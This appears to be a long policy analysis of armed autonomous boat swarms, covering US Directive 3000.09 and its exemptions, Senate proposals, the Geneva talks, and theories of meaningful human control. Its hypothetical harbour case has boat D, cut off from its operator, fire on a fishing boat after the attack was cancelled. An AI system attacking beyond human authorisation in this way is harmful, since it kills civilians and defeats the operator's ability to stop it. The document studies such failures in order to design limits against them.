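Weapons that careful navies develop may spread to states and groups with fewer restraints. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of them.

Explosive boats have already spread. According to The War Zone, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, often used them against merchant ships in the Red Sea and hit the cargo ship Tutor with one in June 2024. That was two years before the United States used its Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, so American restraint would not have kept the Houthis from getting such boats.

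Restraint might achieve more with the software that lets boats recognise vessels and cooperate. This software is hard to develop but easy to copy, so one leak or sale could pass on years of work. But a group willing to hit any merchant ship has little use for software that tells ships apart, and the Houthis did great damage without any known swarm.

Supporters of arming the boats can also argue that refusing would be futile. According to the Lowy Institute, Britain opposed submarines in the early twentieth century while France and Germany wanted them accepted, and submarines became an ordinary weapon because states would not give them up. Sparrow and Lucas suspect that armed autonomous vessels will also become ordinary weapons. Yet states can accept a weapon and still restrict it, as they did with drifting mines in 1907.

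## Rules that states have adopted or are negotiating

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so armed boats fall under the general law of war and whatever rules each government has made for its own forces. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States published the first detailed national policy in 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, dates from January 2023. It binds Pentagon staff but is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval.

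### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's directive is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", require a person to approve each attack, or limit how many boats one operator may supervise.

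Under the Pentagon's testing rules, testers must check that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which in a group of boats may appear only when several sail together. Once a weapon is in service, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order more tests when a software change adds a new operating state. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again. Adding an attack behaviour to a navy's patrol boats would probably lead to new tests, but the director would decide how many.

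The experimental rescue boats left their area in 11 of 24 cases, so an armed version would have fallen well short of meeting the directive's limits on time and area.

The directive mentions lost communications only as a possible cause of failure, along with jamming and spoofing. It requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, but does not specify whether a boat should stop, return or carry on after losing contact. The 2012 edition expressly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. In the 2023 edition, that limit follows only from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons have no such limit, so one could keep attacking without a link as long as it stayed within the intended time and area.

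### Senior review and the exemption for uncrewed vessels

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the US military fields it. The Pentagon's head of policy and the country's second most senior military officer take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of purchasing for the second. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

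Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

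The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is broader than the one for crewed ships. A weapon on a crewed ship qualifies only if it is for local defence against an attack that is urgent or meant to overwhelm the ship. A weapon that defends an uncrewed boat does not have to meet either condition. Software therefore has more freedom to protect empty boats than to protect sailors, which is hard to justify if it is allowed to fire because people might die while it waits for approval. A supporter could reply that an enemy would otherwise destroy the boats one by one, and that an operator must still supervise the weapon.

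Both of these defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This limit does little to protect the crew of an approaching vessel, because militaries ordinarily count ships as equipment.

The supervision requirement may be a stronger limit. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications. On a strict reading, boats that keep firing after losing their link would not qualify for the exemption. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that reading.

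Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and a legal review, and officials have to document why the exemption applies.

### An armed patrol group under the directive

Suppose a navy wants six armed boats to patrol a bay. Whether they need senior review depends on what the navy lets them attack.

| What the boats may attack | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
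| The vessels of one flotilla that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Vessels that attack the boats, while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised | No, because they are defending uncrewed vessels |
| Explosive boats rushing at a crewed ship the group is escorting, while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised | No, because they are defending a crewed ship |
| Any patrol boat of a certain type in the bay until 18:00 | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

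The last arrangement counts as autonomous even though a commander has set the type of target, the place and the hours. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular group of targets, but "a specific type of target" does not count as such a group. Boats that can switch between this arrangement and a semi-autonomous one still need the review.

Before development, the officials would have to verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, stays within the set time and area, and accounts for the risk to vessels that are not targets. They would also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. If the recognition software performed like the classifier in the earlier example, only about 28% of its alarms would be correct. The officials would then have good reason to refuse approval, but they could still grant it because the directive sets no maximum error rate.

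Before fielding the boats, the navy would have to demonstrate that trained operators can exercise judgment when using the finished system. It would also need a way to monitor the boats in service and to reprogram them quickly if they behaved incorrectly. For a group of boats, the demonstration would mean little unless several needed decisions at once.

The navy could avoid the senior review by limiting the boats to firing in their own defence, and could still send them into the same bay. The exemption covers any "operationally deployed" uncrewed vessel, even far from friendly waters. The software might classify a foreign patrol boat that came out to inspect the group as an attacker. The rules of engagement might prevent the boats from firing, but the three officials would never have examined the design.

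The exemption for escorts might not cover pursuit. In the Havoc demonstration, a boat left its formation to chase a "threat vessel". Blocking the vessel as it approached the crewed ship looks like local defence, but pursuing it after it had turned away does not. An armed group programmed to pursue vessels in this way would probably need the review.

### One weapon system or six

The directive does not mention swarms. It applies to a "weapon system" and uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of that term, which covers a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment they need. Six armed boats working together could therefore count as one weapon system or as six.

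If the group is one system, testers have to examine how the boats behave together, and adding a different type of boat or a new way of dividing attacks among them might require new approval. If each boat is a separate system, all six could pass individually without anyone reviewing the software that connects them. Treating the group as one system is safer, as the July 2025 collision off California suggests.

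CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Just Security similarly expects individual weapons to become parts of a larger network, which would make a policy written for single weapons harder to apply. Treating the software as a weapon system would bring the boats' shared task-allocation software under review, even if it ran on a shore computer and every boat just carried out orders.

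### Whether the directive has stopped anything

There is little public evidence that the senior review has ever constrained a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed.

Most of the known uses of armed boats would not have required the review either. In the 2023 Gulf firing, an operator ashore made the decisions to attack, which suggests the weapon was semi-autonomous. The boats at Bandar Abbas were also semi-autonomous if a commander had selected the maintenance facility in advance. If people steered them by camera all the way, the directive might not have applied. It excludes manually guided munitions but includes remotely controlled armed platforms, and a one-way attack boat could be either.

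The directive would have been more relevant to the 2016 Chesapeake Bay patrol if programmers had loaded an attack behaviour, because boats that attacked any vessel of an "enemy" type without an operator selecting it would be autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is reportedly developing autonomous armed jet skis in a project called Whiplash, and according to Just Security, these could eventually become autonomous weapons too.

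### The argument over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. The group also prefers the word "control" to "judgment", because control covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as judgment. The Pentagon removed a reference to loss of control from the 2023 edition, and an official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

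The United States replies that no fixed standard could suit every weapon. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, US diplomats said the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. Just Security lists relevant factors, including what the weapon does, how much time there is and how it might fail. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, while a boat on patrol can usually wait for a human answer.

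The Pentagon could keep its flexible general standard and still publish what it considers appropriate for each type of weapon, such as the longest a boat may go without contact or how many boats one person may supervise. Without such figures, a navy could claim that a supervisor with 22.5 seconds for each decision was exercising appropriate judgment, and outsiders would have no text to prove otherwise.

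The 2023 edition's definition of an "unintended engagement" expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage, so excessive harm to a ferry beside an enemy ship would still count. This weakens another of Human Rights Watch's criticisms, its concern that the edition narrowed the definition to attacks on the wrong target and left out other harm to civilians.

### A revision that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update to the directive by 3 September, 90 days after President Trump signed the memorandum. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 edition as current. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

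The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An armed boat that has lost its communications link does not meet this definition, so a new directive that applied it strictly could set stricter rules for lost links than the 2023 edition does.

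NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats fear the update will instead weaken the safeguards. An April change to the military's targeting doctrine gives them some grounds. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text, which Bloomberg obtained, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it and warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This response covers current practice, not the future uses described in the doctrine.

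The Pentagon also applies its existing guidance unevenly. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the directive's senior reviewers are supposed to verify monitoring in service.

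### The Senate's proposal

Congress could write parts of the directive into law, and a defense secretary could not then rewrite those parts. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the 2027 defense bill. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

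The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang links the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's AI policy, including the Pentagon's action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The committee did not oppose such weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

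These requirements would be harder to meet with a group of boats than with a single weapon. One supervisor cannot take manual control of six boats at once. If the boats divide the work by agreement, the required records would also be spread over six logs, and an attack might destroy some of them. The requirement to keep records could therefore lead designers to choose central planning, or at least boats that report their decisions before they strike.

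The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could record events like the two accidents off California in 2025, though the Navy might argue that the register does not cover unarmed test boats. Even a partly secret register would give testers a count of such incidents, which they now lack.

A bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June covers many of the same issues but leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. The Senate's provisions do not appear to have become law by early December. That month, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the defense bill would support the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon may go ahead without that support, as its internal memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress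 does not act, according to Vincent. The senior testing office that would check autonomous weapons under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Britain, China and Russia

Human Rights Watch lists Britain, China and Russia among ten countries investing in autonomous weapons for land, air or sea. Britain's policy resembles the American one. In 2022 its defence ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A commander who restricted the boats to one type of target, one bay and certain hours might therefore satisfy the policy, even if nobody watched them afterwards.

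China proposed a ban in a 2022 paper for the UN talks, but defined the banned weapons very narrowly, as lethal weapons that have no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would not apply to almost any group of boats with a working stop command. It would not apply to the patrol boats in the Zhuhai drill, because a command centre gave them orders.

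Russia, which has used explosive boats against Ukraine, says the existing law of war is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. None of these three positions settles whether a swarm is one weapon or many, and it is unclear whether any of them would have prevented a known attack by uncrewed boats.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In recent years, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. A 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology. Under that wording, states could treat a swarm as a single weapon but wouldn't have to.

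The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement that Anews quotes.

The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 21 November. Yeni Safak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries there supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

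Supporters of a treaty argue that militaries are already using the technology and that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon. The pending new edition of Directive 3000.09 supports the second point, since a government can loosen its own policy whenever it likes. The United States has argued for voluntary commitments, and in 2021 it proposed a code of conduct that won little support. Like Russia, it holds that the law of war already covers these weapons. The rules on distinction and proportionality do apply, but they do not establish how much a person must know before a group of boats attacks.

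People involved in the talks disagree about how much the conference achieved. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result significant and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both assessments are fair, because states have agreed to write a text for the first time in over a decade of talks but have not agreed to make it binding.

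A treaty's effect on armed boats would depend on its wording. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would mostly not cover boats that attack ships, although the ships have crews. The ban on unpredictable weapons could matter more, but only if states judge the group of boats as a whole, because the group might behave in ways that nobody expected, including its operator, even if each boat followed simple, well-tested rules.

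A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so it might not constrain the United States or Russia. The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, before the experts' mandate ends in late 2028.

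## Proposals for keeping a group under meaningful human control

In 2013 the British government told parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control". Its 2011 military doctrine had described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that the government's promise meant little without more detail, because somebody always sets a few limits before launching a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the group with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate.

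Article 36 set three requirements for each attack. The people responsible must have enough information about the target, including why the system suggested it, and about its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the result. One attack may cover several objects, but Article 36 thinks control stops being meaningful once a system makes several attacks that each need timely consideration. This condition is hard for a group of boats to meet, because navies want such groups partly to deal with several vessels at once.

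Many people later shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that the shorter phrase leaves it unclear whether people should control the weapon, its most important functions or each attack. For example, an operator who can recall any of six boats controls the boats but may have no say in a particular attack.

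### A fishing boat in the harbour approach

The proposals are easier to compare with an example. Six boats, A to F, each armed with two small missiles, guard the approach to a naval harbour in wartime. One operator ashore supervises them and has to approve every attack, but the software treats an approval as permission for the whole group and assigns the attack to whichever boat is best placed.

| Time | Event |
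|---|---|
| 02:00 | A fishing boat with its transponder off strays into the approach. Boat C's software labels it "hostile patrol boat", and boats A and B repeat the label |
| 02:01 | Boat D loses its link with the operator, but can still exchange messages with C |
| 02:02 | C sends an image, and the software asks for permission to attack |
| 02:04 | The operator approves, expecting C to attack. D is closer, so the software gives D the job |
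| 02:05 | A new image from B shows people hauling in nets. The operator cancels the attack, and every boat except D acknowledges |
| 02:06 | D fires |

The group attacked a fishing crew even though it had a human in the loop. The operator took a positive step, as Article 36 requires, but lacked important information. Three boats reported a hostile vessel based on a single observation, and the display did not show that the approval had moved to a boat that could no longer receive a cancellation. It would also be hard to hold the operator fully accountable, since the operator noticed the mistake and sent a cancellation before D fired.

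### Responding to reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain what such an operator is missing. They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, which requires that the process leading someone to act respond to reasons and be the person's own. Somebody acting under a phobia or a powerful drug fails the first test, and somebody who has been brainwashed fails the second. The two philosophers turned these tests into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

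Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that matter and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system that gives the right answer meets this condition only if it would have given a different answer if those facts had been different. For example, one piece of software seemed able to tell wolves from huskies, but it had learned to look for snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

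The same test can be applied to the harbour case by asking whether the group would have behaved differently if an enemy patrol boat had been in the fishing boat's place. Until 02:05 it would not have. After that, five boats responded to the operator's reason for holding fire, but boat D did not. A group therefore meets the tracking condition only if every boat that can fire meets it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helped to design, deploy or operate the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody means any harm. The programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do.

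Similarly, before the harbour attack, a developer may have known that approvals move between boats, while the operator thought only boat C had permission. When different companies supply the boats, the recognition software and the task-allocation software, each company may understand only its own product. A navy could address this by requiring one named officer to understand, before the boats leave port, how the whole group behaves, including what it does with an approval after a link fails.

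An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack can meet both, and would plainly be guilty. Under the theory, people must also decide how reliably a system has to respond to reasons. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Musco Eklund (2020) reviewed the competing definitions and concluded that the concept was still too vague to base regulation on, although the definitions' common elements were a useful starting point. One unsettled question was whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack. If so, a boat whose link has failed, as D's has, would not be allowed to attack.

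### Looking at the whole military process

Ekelhof, who co-wrote the UN study of swarms, questions whether the debate should concentrate on the operator. In a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, she uses an actual kind of military mission to test the usual assumption that a crewed weapon is under meaningful control because someone operates it directly. Her doubt is reasonable, because a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, using coordinates from headquarters, may know less about the target than the people who chose it, checked it and estimated the danger to civilians.

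Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which militaries apply them, and concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Other writers keep the phrase but broaden its meaning. An article in Just Security treats control as a series of human judgments made from a system's design through to its use. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* uses a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants to argue that a debate about the operator alone would overlook the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use in that area.

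This wider view explains much of what went wrong in the harbour. Long before 02:00, people had decided that one operator was enough, that repeated labels could look like separate reports, and that software could move an approval from one boat to another. Better training for the operator would not have corrected any of those decisions.

But a navy could use the wider view to excuse a weak final decision. If forty people exercised careful judgement while designing, testing and planning, officials could describe the attack as under human control even if the operator had twenty seconds to approve it and none of the forty knew that a fishing boat would be there. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) accept that many people share control but insist that earlier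 involvement cannot replace judgement about the specific attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that following an approved targeting procedure is not enough if commanders do not understand what the weapon will do.

The history of air defence suggests this concern is realistic. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes how militaries have automated air-defence systems since the 1960s, until operators often had only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. In the failures she studied, these systems shot down three airliners and, in two incidents in Iraq in 2003, hit friendly forces. Problems in how operators and machines interacted contributed to these failures. Bode argues that by using such systems for decades, states have gradually lowered the quality of control they treat as acceptable. If navies get used to one operator approving attacks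 by six boats, they could come to treat that arrangement as "appropriate" human judgment without anyone having defended it.

### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interaction

Boulanin and colleagues say that people who use an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain what effects it will have in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. They group the measures that could make this possible into three kinds.

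Some measures limit what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with what effect, and what it does when something fails. Others control the surroundings, mainly by keeping civilians away. The rest, such as supervision, training and the ability to intervene, concern how people and the machine interact. Most situations need all three kinds. If an enemy may jam the radio link, for example, supervision becomes unreliable and the limits on the weapon have to be stricter.

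At sea, a navy can control the boats' surroundings by declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone. Boulanin and colleagues report that militaries already use such controls with sea mines and air-defence systems. In the harbour, the navy could warn fishing ports, broadcast the boundaries by radio and send a crewed launch to turn vessels back.

An exclusion zone would also make more of the boats' alarms correct. In the earlier example of 200 vessels, only about 28% of alarms were correct, because 196 of the vessels were harmless. If a zone kept out nine in ten of the harmless vessels, the classifier would wrongly flag about one vessel instead of ten, and about 80% of its alarms would be correct, with no change to the software. The improvement would probably be smaller, because the harmless vessels that still strayed in would include some with broken engines or radios, which may make them look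 suspicious. Boulanin and colleagues stress that even inside a zone, users must distinguish civilians from military targets and weigh the harm.

For the interaction between people and machines, the study cites a formula by two researchers, Murphy and Burke:

number of people = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1 safety officer

If each boat's missiles count as one payload, the harbour group needs 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 people instead of one. A navy that accepted this figure would lose most of the staff savings it hoped for. The formula doesn't account for cooperative software. In the OFFSET exercise, such software let one commander direct over a hundred real and simulated vehicles, although the targets were clearly marked.

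A navy might reasonably choose a number of people between one and thirteen by giving them separate roles. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that different people monitor the targets, the surroundings and the system. A second person watching the system could have noticed at 02:01 that D had dropped out, and told the operator before the approval. They also warn that if a person rubber-stamps the machine's choice, the result may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading as remote-controlled". Adding people helps only if they have the time and information to disagree with the software's choice.

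### Eight limits for six boats

The study discusses limits on a single weapon system, but boats that exchange jobs need some additional limits. The table applies eight limits to the harbour, one at a time.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types: patrol boats only | An attack on a vessel that the software correctly labels "fishing boat" | The wrong label at 02:00 | A new decision for any attacker in another type of craft |
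| Area: targets inside the approach only | Attacks on boats fishing outside it | This boat, which has strayed inside | The group has to let attackers come closer |
| Duration: attacks allowed for 30 minutes at a time | Attacks on vessels that arrive later | This boat, if it arrives within the 30 minutes | A renewal every half-hour, perhaps just as an attack begins |
| Cap: one boat and one missile per approval | A second missile, or other boats joining in | D's first missile | A new approval for each further shot |
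| No passing an approval to another boat | D's attack | An attack by C, if nobody had noticed the nets | A new approval whenever another boat is better placed |
| Expiry: five minutes after the image | An attack after 02:07 | D's attack at 02:06 | Repeated decisions about the same vessel |
| Separate authority: a weapon lock that opens only on a direct signal from the operator | D's attack, because D cannot receive the signal | An attack by C, if nobody had noticed the nets | No attack by any boat that has lost its link |
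| Records of labels, approvals and transfers | Nothing that night, but perhaps the next mistake | D's attack | Very little |

Only two of the eight proposals stop D, and both work because they require permission to reach the boat that fires. A rule letting C relay the operator's cancellation would also have saved the fishing crew, if C and D were still in contact. The limits on target type, area and duration reduce the number of places and hours in which a mistake like the software's can kill somebody, but they do not correct the mistake.

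That reduction can still be large. If fishing boats stray into the approach at random, on average once every twelve hours, the chance that at least one will enter is about 49% during an eight-hour permission to attack and about 4% during a half-hour permission. Sixteen half-hour permissions in a row carry the same total risk as one eight-hour permission, so short periods help only if someone checks the approach before each renewal or leaves the permission off when there is no threat.

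An area limit has to apply to the target as well as the boat. A boat that stays inside the approach could still fire a missile at a vessel several kilometres outside it.

A cap on the number of attacks can fail if the boats lose contact with each other. Suppose the commander allows the group two attacks in total, and the boats keep count by exchanging messages. If the group splits into two halves that cannot communicate, each half could make two attacks, for a total of four. The commander could avoid this by assigning the attacks in advance, one to boat B and one to boat E. The cap would then hold without any radio link, but the boat nearest an attacker might not be one of those allowed to fire.

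These limits slow the response most when an attack is genuine. An explosive boat travelling at 40 knots from 5 kilometres away reaches the harbour in about four minutes. If the operator spends 90 seconds approving an attack by C, then another 90 seconds approving B because C has stalled, only about a minute remains. The operator could save time by naming a reserve in the first approval, such as "C, or B if C reports a fault." The operator still makes the choice, and can check that both boats have working links before naming them.

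If the authority to move were separate from the authority to attack, D could, even without its link, shine a light on the fishing boat, broadcast a warning and block its way. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching for targets.

Records would let an investigator find that D received permission through the software at 02:04, and that A and B never identified the vessel themselves. Each boat could send a short entry to a neighbouring boat before firing, so that the evidence would survive if the sender were lost. Even complete records would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system before it is used.

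### Which limits navies have tested

Limits on target types, area and time are already used for single weapons. Boulanin and colleagues note that most existing autonomous weapons restrict what they may attack. There is less evidence from groups of boats. The boats in the 2016 Chesapeake Bay trial had a list of hostile types, but used it only to decide which vessels to follow. Gonzalez and colleagues' rescue boats crossed a boundary, but it was only one of several preferences, so that study did not test a firm limit.

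The 2023 firing in the Gulf, which had an operator ashore, came closest to testing separate authority for moving and attacking. The Navy did not report cutting the link partway through or letting the boats swap tasks, so the firing did not test the problem that D creates. The Charles River experiment gives some support for record-keeping. Paine and colleagues could establish afterwards which boats had met each intruder, but those boats were unarmed and did not destroy themselves.

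The cap, the ban on passing approvals and the expiry time remain proposals, as far as the published accounts of these trials show, though navies may have tested them in secret. Boulanin and colleagues held a workshop where experts discussed fictional cases, including some on the surface of the sea, and found that no single combination of measures suited every situation, but the workshop did not test the measures on boats.

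A navy could test all eight limits without live weapons by staging the harbour case. The organisers would send in a fishing boat, give one boat a false label and cut another's link at a time the operator did not expect. Each uncrewed boat would record when it would have fired. After many runs, the navy could publish how often a boat would have attacked without a valid approval, and how often the limits would have let a real attacker through.

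### Command by intent

Armies have long used mission command as an alternative to detailed limits. A commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes how supporters of military swarms want to apply this approach to machines. A person would give instructions for the mission, and the swarm would make the smaller decisions and adapt to events in line with the commander's intent.

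In the harbour, the commander might order the group to keep attackers out and leave fishing boats alone. The boats could then rearrange themselves when D dropped out, without waiting for a busy operator. This is an attractive way to direct a patrol but a much riskier way to authorise attacks, because the software lacks a human subordinate's understanding of why the commander gave the order. A lieutenant who saw fishing nets would hold fire even if the software had labelled the vessel hostile. D's software had only the label, so it could follow the order as programmed and still defeat its purpose.

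The two approaches can work together. The US research programme CODE aimed to let uncrewed aircraft coordinate and recommend group actions for a supervisor to approve or reject. The harbour boats could likewise receive their patrol orders as a statement of intent but still need specific approval for each attack.

### Groups that perhaps should not be armed

Hälterlein doubts that either supervision or advance programming can remove the danger from a swarm whose behaviour emerges from its members' interactions. A small change in one machine can disproportionately affect the whole group. Even in simulation, the same scenario can produce drastically different results depending on how the swarm starts out.

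Hälterlein's argument can support a ban, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, though he does not call for one. If nobody can be reasonably certain what a self-organising group will do, its users cannot meet Boulanin and colleagues' first requirement, and a navy should not arm it.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli are less pessimistic. They acknowledge that no general method seems to explain how rules for individual robots produce a group's behaviour, but they deny that swarming inevitably means losing human control, because designers can choose how a group receives orders and coordinates. The harbour case supports them on one important point. If no boat can fire without an approval addressed to it, permission to attack remains simple even when the boats' movements are partly unpredictable, and the operator does not need to predict which boat will reach the fishing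 boat first.

This answer works for boats that carry missiles behind a reliable lock, but not for one-way attack boats that have no such lock, or for groups that a navy wants to keep fighting after jamming cuts them off. If the boats in such a group also choose their targets through their interactions, the argument against arming them is strong. A navy that disagreed would need to test the whole group's choice of targets with links failing and civilian vessels present. None of the published trials described here did that.
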